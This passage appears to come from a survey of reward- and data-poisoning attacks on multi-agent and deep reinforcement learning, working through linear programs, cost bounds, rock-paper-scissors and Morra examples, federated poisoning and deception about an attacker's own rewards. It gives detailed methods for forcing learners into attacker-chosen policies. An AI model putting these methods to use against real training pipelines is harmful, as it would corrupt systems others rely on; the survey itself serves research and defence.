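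Q(s, target action, others' actions) ≥ Q(s, a, others' actions) + ε.

"Markov perfect" means the condition also applies in states the target policy never visits. Such an equilibrium is unique. The attacker needs to know only that the learners never take an action that is worse than another in every case, not which algorithm they use.

In a one-step game, the attacker solves a linear program that minimises the total change to the recorded rewards subject to these inequalities. The number of inequalities grows quickly with the number of players, because each player's target action has to beat every alternative for every combination of the others' actions. With two actions each, two players need 4 inequalities and ten players need 5,120.

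In the example, the program can make both players take action 2 with a total change of just over 40. For each player and each action of the other, it closes a gap of 1 by changing the rewards of the outcome that has only 10 records. Reversing both players' preferences this way takes a third of the change that the separate attacks would make for a target that was already dominant.

In a game with several steps, the Q-values are calculated as if everyone follows the target policy from the next step on. A learner therefore has to expect the others to follow it later, which it cannot check from its own rewards. The claim that learners need only avoid dominated actions is strictly true only for the last step.

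### Uncertain learners and missing records

When learners plan with ranges of plausible values, the attacker again has to put the target action's range above every other action's range by the margin. In a game with several steps, the attacker does this for the Q-values, working backwards from the last step. The target is then dominant in every game consistent with the altered data.

Uncertainty about later steps adds to the uncertainty about earlier ones, so longer games require more data. Wu and colleagues prove that an attack exists if each joint action has at least

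4b² · (H + 1)² · ln(H · S · A / δ) / (2b − ε)²

records in every state at every step. Here rewards lie between −b and b, H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions, and δ the accepted probability that the ranges are wrong. With b = 1, 20 states, two players with two actions each, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 33 records for a game of one step and about 1,300 for a game of ten. More data can therefore make the attack possible, although it also gives the attacker more records to alter.

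The attack needs every joint action in the data because a dominant action must be better for its player whatever the other players do. If the data lack a joint action in which some player departs from the target, an optimistic learner may assume that it gives that player the highest possible reward, and no target action can beat that by a margin. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state, so few real datasets would contain them all.

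### The cheapest and dearest games

The total change depends on the dominance gaps. For each player and each combination of the others' actions, the gap is the amount by which the target action falls short of beating the best alternative by the margin, after allowing for uncertainty. In a one-step game, the smallest total change is at least the sum of the gaps times the lowest number of records for any joint action, and at most that sum times the highest number, apart from a small correction for the limits on rewards. In the example with action 2 as the target, the four gaps add up to just over 4 and the lowest and highest record counts are 10 and 90, so the bounds are about 40 and 360.

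When a game has several steps, the general lower bound on how much the attacker must change the rewards covers only the last step. Earlier steps may need no additional changes, because changing later rewards also changes the value of earlier actions. Later changes no longer suffice if the learners consider it plausible that every next state is equally likely whatever they do. The attacker then has to change the rewards at each step separately, so in this respect uncertainty about transitions increases the total change needed.

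The cheapest games are those in which the target is already dominant by a sufficient margin, and they cost nothing. In the dearest, every player receives −b for the target action and b for any other. Wu and colleagues prove that such a game costs at least

N · n · k^(n−1) · (2b + 2ρ + ε)

per state and step, where N is the number of records of each joint action, n the number of players, k the number of actions per player and ρ the uncertainty in each reward. With b = 1, two actions each, 100 records per joint action and negligible ρ and ε, the total is 800 for two players and 1,024,000 for ten.

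Wu and colleagues attribute this exponential growth to assuming so little about the learners. But the dataset also grows exponentially when it has to contain every joint action. The two-player dataset has 400 records with two rewards each, and the ten-player dataset has 102,400 records with ten rewards each. In both cases, the attacker changes each recorded reward by 1 on average, so adding players doesn't make the dataset harder to attack relative to its size.

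### Settling for a Nash equilibrium

An attacker can often save effort by making the target a Nash equilibrium instead of a dominant one. The target must then be the only equilibrium, or the learners may choose another. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A single number R then describes each outcome, and the row player wants it high while the column player wants it low.

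They define the unique Nash set of a target as the set of all games in which the target is the only Nash equilibrium. For a target without randomness, a game belongs to this set exactly when

R(other row, target column) < R(target) < R(target row, other column)

for every other row and column. In words, each player would do strictly worse by departing alone.

A general game can have several such equilibria, but a zero-sum game can have at most one. If two pairs of strategies are equilibria of a zero-sum game, swapping their row strategies gives two pairs that are also equilibria. So if a second equilibrium had a different row strategy, that strategy and the target column would also form an equilibrium. This is impossible because the target row is the only best reply to the target column. The same argument applies to the columns.

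The inequalities are linear once the attacker replaces "less than" with "less by at least ε". The attack succeeds if the inequalities hold for every game the learners might infer from the altered data. In a Markov game, the attacker applies them to the Q-values in each state at each step. These constraints make the target pair the equilibrium, so the value of the next state equals the Q-value of the target pair there. The problem is therefore again a linear program.

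The inequalities involve only the target's row and column. With ten actions per player, the attacker must satisfy 18 inequalities instead of the 180 that dominance requires, and needs records of 19 joint actions instead of 100.

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Suppose a dataset contains each outcome of rock-paper-scissors once, and the attacker wants both players to choose rock. The row player's reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Wu and colleagues use this target with a margin of 0.01, but their dataset contains only the five outcomes in which at least one player chooses rock. The dominance figures below extend their example to all nine outcomes. The table lists every reward that changes, with the row player's choice first.

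| Outcome | True reward | Altered to make rock the only Nash equilibrium | Altered to make rock dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock against paper | −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Paper against rock | 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Paper against scissors | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Scissors against paper | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total change | | 2.02 | 4.02 |

The Nash attack makes paper lose slightly to rock. Scissors already loses to rock, so neither player can gain by switching from rock while the other keeps playing it. However, scissors is still the row player's best choice against paper. Rock is dominant only if it is also the best choice against paper and scissors, which takes twice as much total change to the rewards.

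The difference between the two attacks can be much smaller. In matching pennies, the row player wins if both players make the same choice, and the column player wins otherwise. With 100 random records of each outcome, Wu and colleagues report a total change of about 99 for the Nash attack on the target "both choose heads" and 198 for the dominance attack. These figures are misleading because the dominance figure appears to count both players' rewards, while the Nash figure counts the single number that sets both. Raising the row player's reward when the row player chooses heads and the column player chooses tails is enough to make heads dominant for both players, so the two attacks need nearly the same total change when counted the same way.

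### Payoffs from a fixed list

An altered reward of 0.01 would look odd in a game whose rewards are always −1, 0 or 1, so *The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires every altered payoff to come from a fixed list. In a zero-sum game, the list must contain at least three values, because the target's payoff has to lie strictly between two others. In a game where each player has a separate payoff, two values are enough to make any target dominant, because the attacker can give each player the higher value for the target action and the lower value for every other action.

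The list also makes the optimal change easy to find in a zero-sum game. The attacker tries each allowed value for the target's payoff, moves every other payoff to the nearest allowed value that satisfies the inequalities, and then picks the result with the smallest total change. This gives the exact optimum without an arbitrary margin, because unequal payoffs must differ by at least one step on the list.

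In rock-paper-scissors, the restriction raises the total change from 2.02 to 4 for the Nash attack and from 4.02 to 6 for dominance when the attacker changes a published payoff table. In a recorded dataset, the attacker can avoid this increase by mixing natural payoffs, as in the discrete design for repeated games. For example, if the dataset has 200 records of rock against paper, each with a reward of −1, changing 101 of them to 1 raises the average reward to 0.01, and the average change across all 200 records is still 1.01.

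### Targets that mix actions

A random policy can never be a single agent's only best policy. If a random choice between two actions is best, both actions must be equally good, so always taking either one is just as good. In a game, however, the only equilibrium can be random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player has to choose all three actions equally often because an opponent could exploit any preference.

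In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) extend the attack to such targets, again for two-player zero-sum games. They point out that players may become suspicious if an altered game always leads them to the same action. A benevolent designer may also want randomness, for instance to spread traffic over all available roads.

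Three conditions make a mixed target the only equilibrium:

- All the actions that a player mixes earn exactly the same against the opponent's target mix.
- Every other action earns strictly less.
- The equations for the mixing probabilities have only one solution.

The last condition requires both players to mix the same number of actions. Suppose the row player mixes three actions and the column player only two. The row player's three probabilities must add up to 1 and make the column player's two actions equally good. These are two equations for three unknowns, so if one solution mixes all three actions, there are infinitely many others nearby. Equal numbers are also sufficient if the designer can choose any payoffs within a range and the desired average payoff lies strictly inside that range. In a Markov game, the numbers have to match in every state at every step.

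Suppose the attacker wants both players in rock-paper-scissors to choose rock half the time and each of the other actions a quarter of the time. The attacker can do this by doubling the stakes between paper and scissors. Against the target mix, paper now earns ½ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = 0, scissors earns −½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 0, and rock earns 0 as before. Two payoffs change by 1 each, for a total of 2, which is the smallest total that achieves this target.

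The only nonlinear requirement is that the game have a single solution. Wu and colleagues first ignore it and solve the remaining problem as a convex program. They then add a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game that already has the target as its only equilibrium. With probability 1, the resulting game has a single solution. Its objective value approaches the true minimum as the margins shrink. On a laptop, the method solved games with 512 actions per player in about 10 seconds.

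The designer can also change a game's expected payoff without changing how people should play it. In a simple version of the finger game Morra, two players each show one or two fingers. The first player wins the total number of fingers if it is even and loses that number if it is odd. In equilibrium, each player shows one finger with probability 7/12, and the first player loses an average of 1/12 per round. Changing the payoffs from 2, −3, −3 and 4 to about 2.04, −2.86, −2.86 and 4 makes the game fair and keeps the equilibrium the same. An attacker could use the same method to favour one player, and nobody would notice from the players' choices.

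The method assumes that players know the altered payoffs exactly. When they estimate payoffs from data, the attacker cannot install an exact mix, because any error in the payoffs shifts the probabilities. The shift can be small, however. If both players in the example estimated the stakes between paper and scissors at 2.1 instead of 2, they would choose rock 51.2 percent of the time instead of 50, a difference few attackers would mind. A target without randomness avoids even this shift as long as the errors stay within the margin.

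### What each target assumes about the learners

The table compares the three targets in rock-paper-scissors. The last column gives the average change to the shared reward per round if the players repeat the altered game and follow the target.

| Target for both players | What the learners must do | Total change to the payoff table | Change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, as a dominant strategy | Avoid actions that are worse whatever the other does | 4.02 | 0 |
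| Rock, as the only Nash equilibrium | Reach an equilibrium | 2.02 | 0 |
| Rock half the time, as the only Nash equilibrium | Reach an equilibrium with exact payoffs | 2 | 0.125 |

Only in online attacks, a mixed target can take small reward changes to install but large total changes to maintain. The players in the example meet with paper against scissors in one round out of eight, and the attacker has to change the reward by 1 each time, which adds up to about 125,000 over a million rounds. The attacker can avoid these continuing changes only by leaving the payoffs of all outcomes in the mix unchanged.

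In zero-sum games, dominance adds less reliability for the attacker than the size of the reward changes it requires would suggest. Han and colleagues note that a strict Nash equilibrium of such a game is also its only coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of equilibrium that the average play of no-regret learners approaches. Their average play therefore approaches the strict Nash equilibrium even without dominance.

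A short calculation shows how quickly no-regret learners would reach the target. Suppose the players choose row a and column b in some round. By not playing the target row, the row player loses R(target row, b) − R(a, b). By not playing the target column, the column player loses R(a, b) − R(a, target column). The terms R(a, b) cancel when these losses are added, which leaves

R(target row, b) − R(a, target column).

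This is at least ε for each player who departed from the target. The total number of departures is therefore at most the sum of the two players' regrets divided by ε. Dominance gives the same kind of limit, so an attacker who expects no-regret learners in a zero-sum game can use the condition with the lower attack cost.

Outside zero-sum games, dominance is much more valuable. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, penalising a player only for betraying a partner who cooperates would leave mutual betrayal as a second equilibrium. Dominance also suits learners that see only their own rewards, because in a one-step game each can identify its best action without knowing the others' rewards.

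### False beliefs about another player's rewards

An attacker who is one of the players may not need to alter the victim's rewards. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a player who spreads false information about its own rewards. In an auction, a bidder might do this by understating its intended bid so that others bid less. In the paper's example, the victim chooses up or down and the attacker chooses left or right. The victim's reward is listed first.

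| | Attacker goes left | Attacker goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Victim goes up | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Victim goes down | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The attacker never does worse by going left. A victim who knows this goes down and earns 1, while the attacker earns 0. If the victim is convinced that the attacker prefers to go right, the victim goes up. The attacker then goes left and earns 5, and the victim earns 0.

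Finding the best lie could be very hard, because it depends on everything the victim might infer from it. McMahan and colleagues simplify the problem by considering only false rewards that make one of the attacker's actions appear dominant. A victim who believes the rewards and assumes that the attacker is rational will expect that action. For each of its actions, the attacker works out how the victim would respond and computes what it could really earn against that response. If the victim has several equally good responses, the attacker assumes the one that is worst for itself. In a Markov game, the attacker repeats this for each state, starting from the last step. The method takes time polynomial in the size of the game.

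This attack does not require changing any record of the victim's rewards, but it assumes more about the victim than the dataset attacks do. The victim has to believe what it is told about the attacker's rewards and respond to the behaviour they imply. The attacker also has less control, because it can only lead the victim to an action that is a best response to something the attacker might do. It could therefore never make a player take action 2 in the game at the start of this section.

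A victim can limit the damage by ignoring the information. In the example, a victim who chooses up or down with equal probability earns 0.5 on average whatever the attacker does. The attacker can still go left and earn 2.5, half of what it would earn if the victim believed the lie. But if the attacker is telling the truth, the victim would do better to trust it and earn 1. If the game is repeated, the victim can also compare the attacker's stated preference with its actions, and would see it go left in the first round.

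## Attacking several agents while they learn

An attacker who stands between several learning agents and their environment can alter the rewards the agents receive and can replace their actions before the environment responds. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) study what each method can achieve in a Markov game when both true and altered rewards must lie between 0 and 1. They measure the attacker's manipulation as the total change to all agents' rewards plus the number of replaced actions. An attack succeeds efficiently if both this total and the number of departures from the target policy are sublinear.

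### Why replacing actions can fail

Their first counterexample is a game with one state and one step. Two agents each cooperate or defect, and both always receive the same reward: 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect.

When the attacker replaces actions, both agents' rewards change together and remain equal. In a game with equal rewards, the joint action with the highest reward is always an equilibrium. For joint defection to be the only equilibrium, it must therefore appear to give a higher reward than every other joint action. But every outcome the attacker can produce gives at least 0.1, and joint defection gives 0.1 when the attacker doesn't replace it, so it can't meet this condition unless the attacker replaces it too.

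The attacker therefore has to make joint defection more rewarding by sometimes carrying out a different joint action when both agents defect. To raise the average reward for joint defection by 0.09, the attacker has to replace it with joint cooperation in a tenth of all rounds. Each replacement changes two actions, so the attacker changes about 200,000 actions in a million rounds, and this number grows in proportion to T.

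The theorem covers only attacks that follow one fixed rule for each state and joint action. An attack that changes over time can avoid the theorem's conclusion in this game, much as a fading bonus can force "always move" in the two-state example. In round t, let the attacker carry out joint cooperation with probability t^(−1/4) if both agents defect, half that probability if one defects, and zero if neither does. The rest of the time, it carries out joint defection. Defecting is then better by 0.45 · t^(−1/4) whatever the other agent does. If the learners' regret stays of order √T even when rewards change, the attacker replaces on the order of T^(3/4) actions, which is sublinear in T.

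Replacing actions by a fixed rule does work if, in every state, some joint action leaves every agent worse off than the target does. For example, the attacker could make one agent cooperate and the other defect, because joint defection is worse for both. If one agent departs from this target, the attacker replaces the agents' actions with the target with probability 0.75 and with joint defection otherwise. If both depart, the probability of the target drops to 0.5. The agents then earn an average of 0.5 if neither departs, 0.4 if one does and 0.3 if both do, so each does better by complying.

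### Why altering rewards can fail

In the same one-step game, an attacker who alters rewards can easily force joint defection by reporting a reward of 0 to any agent that cooperates. Liu and Lai's counterexample for reward attacks needs a second step, because the attacker's obstacle is the state that follows the first.

The agents start in state 1. If both defect, they go to state 2 with probability 0.9 and to state 3 with probability 0.1. After any other joint action, the probabilities are reversed. Joint defection pays 0.2 in state 1, 0.1 in state 2 and 0.9 in state 3, and the attacker wants both agents to defect everywhere. Following this target earns each agent

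0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38.

If one agent cooperates in the first step and both defect afterwards, the attacker can report a reward of 0 for the first step, but each agent can still expect 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 from the second step. As in the single-agent example of Rangi and colleagues, departing from the target leads to a better state. A small fading bonus cannot make up the shortfall of 0.44.

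The remedy that changes the rewards least is to lower the reward for joint defection in state 3 from 0.9 to just under 0.35. Agents reach that state in a tenth of episodes even when they follow the target, so the attacker has to change the two agents' rewards by a total of about 110,000 in every million episodes.

Liu and Lai also give a condition under which altering rewards is enough. At every step, the target's reward must exceed the number of remaining steps times the difference between the highest and lowest reward in the game. The attacker can then penalise a departure from the target by more than the agent could gain later. In a ten-step game with rewards between 0.5 and 0.55, the target's reward at the first step must exceed 0.45, so the condition holds. With rewards between 0.5 and 0.6, it would have to exceed 0.9, so the condition fails.

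### The mixed attack

An attacker who can change both actions and rewards needs neither condition. When an agent chooses an action other than its target action, Liu and Lai's mixed attack replaces it with the target action and reports a reward of 0, as the combined attack of Rangi and colleagues does with a single learner. This makes the target the only equilibrium, provided that every target action gives every agent a positive average reward.

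If each of m agents has a regret of at most R, and R_min is the lowest average reward for following the target, the agents depart from the target at most m · R / R_min times in expectation. The number of replaced actions plus the total change in rewards is at most twice that. In the one-step game, two agents with a regret of 1,000 each depart at most 20,000 times. The attacker replaces one action and changes rewards by 0.1 for each departure, which adds up to at most 22,000. An attacker who only replaces actions by a fixed rule would have to replace about 200,000 in a million rounds to create a similar margin.

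This attack requires no knowledge of the game, but the attacker must know its target policy. Liu and Lai call such an attacker gray-box. Their white-box attacker knows the whole game. Their black-box attacker knows neither the game nor the best target policy, and only observes a reward of its own after each step.

The black-box attacker first chooses all the agents' actions and reports a reward of 1 for every action while it searches for the policy that earns it the most reward. It then uses the mixed attack to make the agents follow that policy. Liu and Lai prove a bound for agents that use V-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns separately from its own actions and rewards. If the attacker explores for K^(2/3) of K episodes, its attack cost and lost reward are both of order K^(2/3).

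The bound is too loose to predict what happens in the paper's own simulation. Three robots collect cans for six steps per episode and choose between cautious and aggressive behaviour, depending on their battery level. Out of ten million episodes, the attacker would spend about 46,000 exploring. The bound then guarantees, with at least 95 percent probability, only that the policy the attacker finds falls short of the best by no more than about 50 per episode, although no robot can earn as much as 7. In the simulation, the black-box attacker nearly matched one that had been given the target.

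Another simulation used the three-state game, again with V-learning and ten million episodes. When the target was to defect in every state, the mixed attack's cost grew sublinearly, while the costs of the action-only and reward-only attacks grew in proportion to time. When the target met both conditions, all three attacks had sublinear costs. These results agree with the theorems, but they come from one learning algorithm in very small games.

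### Controlling another agent

The mixed attack requires access to every agent. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who controls only the behaviour of the victim's partner during training. The attacker alters no reward signal. But the victim's rewards and next states depend on what both agents do, so a change in the partner's behaviour gives the victim a different environment to learn from. If the partner takes action b with probability π(b | s) in state s, the victim's average reward for its own action a is

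Σ π(b | s) · R(s, a, b),

and its transition probabilities are averages of the same kind.

In the paper's one-step example, the partner chooses a or b, and the victim can choose a, choose b or do nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the partner, r for doing nothing and 0 otherwise. Normally, the partner always chooses a, so the victim does too. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing.

Suppose the partner chooses a with probability q. The victim then earns q from choosing a and 1 − q from choosing b, and one of these is always at least 0.5. Doing nothing can therefore be best by a margin of ε only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. With r = 0.4, no behaviour of the partner can make doing nothing the best choice, but an attacker who could set rewards freely would succeed at once.

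With r = 0.7 and a margin of 0.1, the attack is possible if q is between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest change is to have the partner choose b in 40 percent of rounds. The partner has to keep doing this as long as the victim is learning, or the victim would discover that choosing a gives a reward of 1. Mohammadi and colleagues measure the size of an attack by how far the partner's probabilities move from their usual values, which here is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. This measure does not count rounds, so an attack that is small by this measure may still require the attacker to intervene often.

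### Why the best behaviour is hard to find

The attacker can check whether a given partner policy works by computing the victim's best response, but finding a policy that works is much harder. Changing the partner's behaviour in one state changes the victim's rewards there and can also change how often the victim reaches other states. The partner's action probabilities are therefore multiplied by visit frequencies that depend on those same probabilities, so the problem is no longer convex.

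Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether any successful partner policy exists is NP-hard. They translate 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into an attack problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, with conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A fast method for every attack problem would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Finding an optimal attack is at least as hard, since a solution would also settle whether a successful attack exists.

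The problem becomes tractable if the partner affects only the victim's rewards and the victim keeps visiting every state. Mohammadi and colleagues also bound the minimum cost in this case. In the example with r = 0.7, their lower bound is 0.15 and their upper bound is 1.6, while the true minimum is 0.8.

The search proposed for the general case holds the visit frequencies fixed, solves the resulting convex problem for a small change in the partner's policy, then recalculates the frequencies and repeats. It may miss an attack that exists. In tests on a navigation task with nine states and a warehouse where the partner controls demand, it found attacks that changed the partner's policy less than those found by simpler methods. It sometimes found none, especially when the victim learned less precisely or the attacker had only partial control of the partner.

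A second method alternately trains neural networks for the partner and a model of the victim. In one test, the victim's task is to reach a goal on a line, and the partner can block its way so that it learns to stop short. With enough weight on the attacker's objective, the method came closer to the target behaviour than simple hand-written strategies did. But in the navigation task, it did no better than the alternatives. The hardness proof concerns the worst case, so it does not guarantee that any particular pair of agents is safe from attack.

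### Poisoning one participant in federated learning

In federated reinforcement learning, several agents learn the same task in separate copies of the environment. They keep their data private and send only their neural networks' weights to a server. The server averages the weights and sends the result back, and each agent continues training from it. *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi) describes an attack in which one agent trains on altered rewards and the averaging spreads what it has learned to the others.

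If three honest agents submit a value of 1 for some weight and the attacker submits −1, the average is 0.5. With 99 honest agents, it is 0.98. The attacker therefore needs an update that does a lot of harm for its size. After each batch of experience, it calculates g, the direction in which changing the rewards would raise its training objective fastest, and moves them the opposite way:

altered rewards = true rewards − ε · g / ‖g‖.

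The budget ε is the Euclidean size of the change to the whole sequence of rewards. Many algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates how good each state is, and the server averages the critics too. The attacker uses a private critic, trained on the true rewards, to choose its changes, and submits a public critic trained on the altered rewards to the server.

Ma, Etesami and Rathi prove that an attack with a small enough budget lowers the average performance of the shared policy if the attacker acts only in the latest round and each agent takes a single training step. The proof also requires a quantity B to be positive. B measures whether the altered rewards push the shared policy in a harmful direction, so this condition assumes much of the conclusion. The largest drop the theorem guarantees is inversely proportional to the square of the number of agents, so, other things being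 equal, it is 625 times smaller with 100 agents than with four.

Ma, Etesami and Rathi ran experiments on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and controlling walking robots, with 200 rounds of averaging and five local training steps per round. With a budget of 1, a single attacker clearly reduced the shared policy's reward in systems of up to three or four agents, depending on the task. Random changes to the rewards did much less damage. The losses are reported as learning curves averaged over five runs, without a common measure across tasks. An earlier version, *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023), describes the damage as very clear in the pole-balancing task CartPole but less so in a similar task, InvertedPendulum.

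With a budget of 100, one attacker could affect a system of 100 agents. That budget is enormous for some tasks, such as CartPole, where the normal reward is 1 per step and the budget, spread evenly over 200 steps, changes each reward by about 7. With the small budget, the attack on CartPole still worked in systems of up to 100 agents as long as a quarter of them were compromised.

In the tested defence, the server runs each submitted policy for ten episodes and weights it in proportion to its average reward, so policies that earn 180 and 20 get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This reduced the damage in three tasks but failed on HalfCheetah, a running-robot task. The formula may partly explain the failure, because it assumes positive rewards and HalfCheetah can produce negative ones. Average rewards of 100 and −50 would give weights of 2 and −1. The tests had only two agents, one of them compromised,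 which is a hard case for any defence. The defence also requires the server to have its own copy of the task.

Servers can instead combine updates using rules that resist outliers, such as taking the median of each weight. Zheng and Chen (2026) found in *When to Intervene?* that ten attackers among 30 participants still reduced performance in most tests on three small tasks, although these attackers manipulated the updates directly instead of the rewards.

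### What each attacker needs

| | Mixed attack | Controlling the partner | Federated poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must compromise | Every agent's actions and rewards | One other agent's behaviour | One or more participants' rewards |
| Must know | The target policy | The environment, or a way to train against a copy of the victim | Its own observations and the shared network |
| Amount needed | Sublinear total if target rewards are positive | A lasting change in behaviour, which may not exist | About a quarter to a third of participants with a small budget |
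| Proved | Success against low-regret learners | Hardness, and bounds on the cost in special cases | Harm in a single round, under strong conditions |
| Measured | Costs in two small games | Attacks found in navigation, warehouse and movement tasks | Lost reward in simulated control tasks |

Only the mixed attack is proven to make the agents adopt a chosen policy at sublinear attack cost, and it requires the most access. The share of participants needed for federated poisoning was measured on particular tasks and budgets, so the operator of a server with many participants cannot rely on it as a safe limit.

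## Experiments on deep reinforcement learning

Proofs that an attacker can force a policy with little change to the rewards usually assume a learner that keeps a table, works with known features or has guaranteed low regret. Most current agents meet none of these conditions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates values or chooses actions, using the same weights for every state. In the two-state example, a penalty for staying in A changes one entry of a Q-table. A network trained on the same penalty may also lower its estimate for staying in B, or for moving. An attack can therefore affect states where the attacker altered nothing, or discourage target actions that the attacker meant to leave alone.

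Many deep reinforcement learning agents also store past experiences in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it. If the agent draws 100 stored experiences after every step, it uses each one about 100 times on average. An altered reward then keeps influencing the agent long after the attack ends, but so do the true rewards stored before the attack. Sun and colleagues extended their attack to SAC, an algorithm with such a buffer, and sharply reduced the reward it earned. However, the attacker in that test could alter every batch the agent drew, which requires access to the agent's memory, not just its reward channel.

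Nobody has proved regret bounds for the common deep algorithms, so Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume something similar. After T steps in an unchanging environment, the learner has a nearly optimal policy with probability at least 1 − p, and its actions have differed from the best ones by at most δ on average. When the actions form a short list, their attacks then alter at most

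(1 − p) · δ · T + p · T

rewards in expectation. With δ = 0.02 and p = 0.05, this is 69,000 in a million steps. The assumption doesn't require δ or p to shrink in longer runs, so the bound grows in proportion to T and gives no sublinear cost.

### Attacks that only lower performance

Most attacks on deep learners, such as Zhang and colleagues' attack on a deep Q-network, aim only to ruin performance. This is easier than making the learner adopt a specific policy, because many different policies perform badly.

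Sun and colleagues split the attacker's task into deciding when to alter rewards and how. After each batch of experience, the attacker computes the policies the learner would adopt from the true rewards and from altered ones. If the two policies differ more than they did for most earlier batches, the attacker uses part of its budget to alter this batch. To choose the alterations, it trains its own value network on the true rewards and shifts the rewards in the direction that most lowers the estimated value of the learner's next policy. The black-box version imitates the learner's policy but still needs to know the learner's algorithm.

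The experiments tested the attack on four algorithms that adjust the policy directly, including PPO and A2C, across five simulated tasks such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and running. Averaged over 10 random seeds, the attack lowered the reward more than random alterations did, and random alterations sometimes helped the learner. A version that attacked at random times usually did less damage, which is good evidence that timing matters. The results are learning curves for small networks, with two layers of 64 units, and PPO was trained for only 1,000 episodes. They show that the attack disrupts early learning, but they don't show whether the learner would recover over a long training run.

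The attacks of Xu and colleagues do harm without first finding out which behaviour is worst, a step that Sun and colleagues had argued was necessary. They can skip it because almost any arbitrary restriction does harm. In their action evasion attack, the attacker picks a random policy and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent takes an action close to the one the policy prescribes. The agent learns to avoid one arbitrary action in every state. In a maze, that action will be the only way forward at some crossroads, so the agent never gets out. In an open space the agent can take another route, so Xu and colleagues also propose an action inducing attack, which penalises every action except those close to the random policy's. Neither attack requires knowledge of the algorithm or the environment's dynamics.

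The experiments tested both attacks on eight tasks, with 10 runs each. The attacks targeted two variants of the deep Q-network on tasks with a few discrete actions, and DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on simulated robots. The table gives results for Hopper, a one-legged robot, over 600,000 training steps. The attacker changes each altered reward by 25. The figures are the average reward per episode of the best policy the agent found at any point in training, which is a strict test because a single good policy counts against the attacker. Without an attack, TD3 reached 3,502 and SAC 3,496.

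| Share of steps altered | TD3, random times | TD3, action evasion | SAC, random times | SAC, action evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,468 | 3,463 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,414 | 3,335 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 3,355 | 2,220 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 3,492 | 55 |

The damage appears suddenly, between budgets of 0.5 and 2 percent, probably because the budget has to last until the agent has stopped trying the penalised actions. After that, the agent rarely takes them, so it rarely discovers their true rewards. Both attacks had little effect on one variant of the deep Q-network in the spacecraft task, and Xu and colleagues suspect that their assumption about the learner fails there.

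An online attacker can steer the agent away from good behaviour so that it never sees any, but an offline attacker who alters only the rewards cannot remove good behaviour from the recorded dataset. The policy contrast attack, which Xu and colleagues designed for pessimistic offline learners, therefore makes good behaviour in the data look bad and bad behaviour look good. They assume that the learner finds a policy within δ of the best one that the data support. The attack is then certain to work if, under the altered rewards, some bad supported policy scores more than δ higher than every good one. If the best supported policy is worth 100, a bad one is worth 20 and δ is 5, the attacker has to shift the two values by a combined total of more than 85. The bad policy must also score more than 5 higher than every other good policy.

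The attacker faces a limit on the change to any single reward and a limit on the total change. On standard datasets of simulated control tasks, the attack did much more damage than flipping the signs of randomly chosen rewards. Earlier studies tested robust offline learners with such random flips, so they probably made those learners look safer than they are.

### Attacks that install a chosen policy

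Sun and colleagues also tried to install a target policy in the pole-balancing and spacecraft tasks, but they tested only "always go right". Their attack made the learner choose this action in most steps. A network can represent such a policy by favouring one output in every state, so the result is little evidence that the attack would work for targets that require different actions in different states.

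Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested more varied targets. Their attacker reports

true reward − Δ · d(action, target action),

where d is the distance between the two actions as a fraction of the largest possible distance. With discrete actions, d is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. This is the familiar penalty for departures, except that the attacker uses the same Δ in every state and doesn't calculate how much each one needs. The attacker only has to store the target policy and look up its action at each step.

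The target policies in the experiments were randomly generated, fully trained, or between the two in performance. The table shows the average distance between the agent's actions and the target's during training. The last column gives the difference in average reward per step between the best and worst policies, as estimated by Xu, Zeng and Singh.

| Task and learner | Target | Distance without attack | Distance under attack | Average change per step | Normal reward range per step |
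|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, deep Q-network | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Acrobot, deep Q-network | Trained | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| CartPole, deep Q-network | Trained | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Trained | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Trained | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 | 5 |

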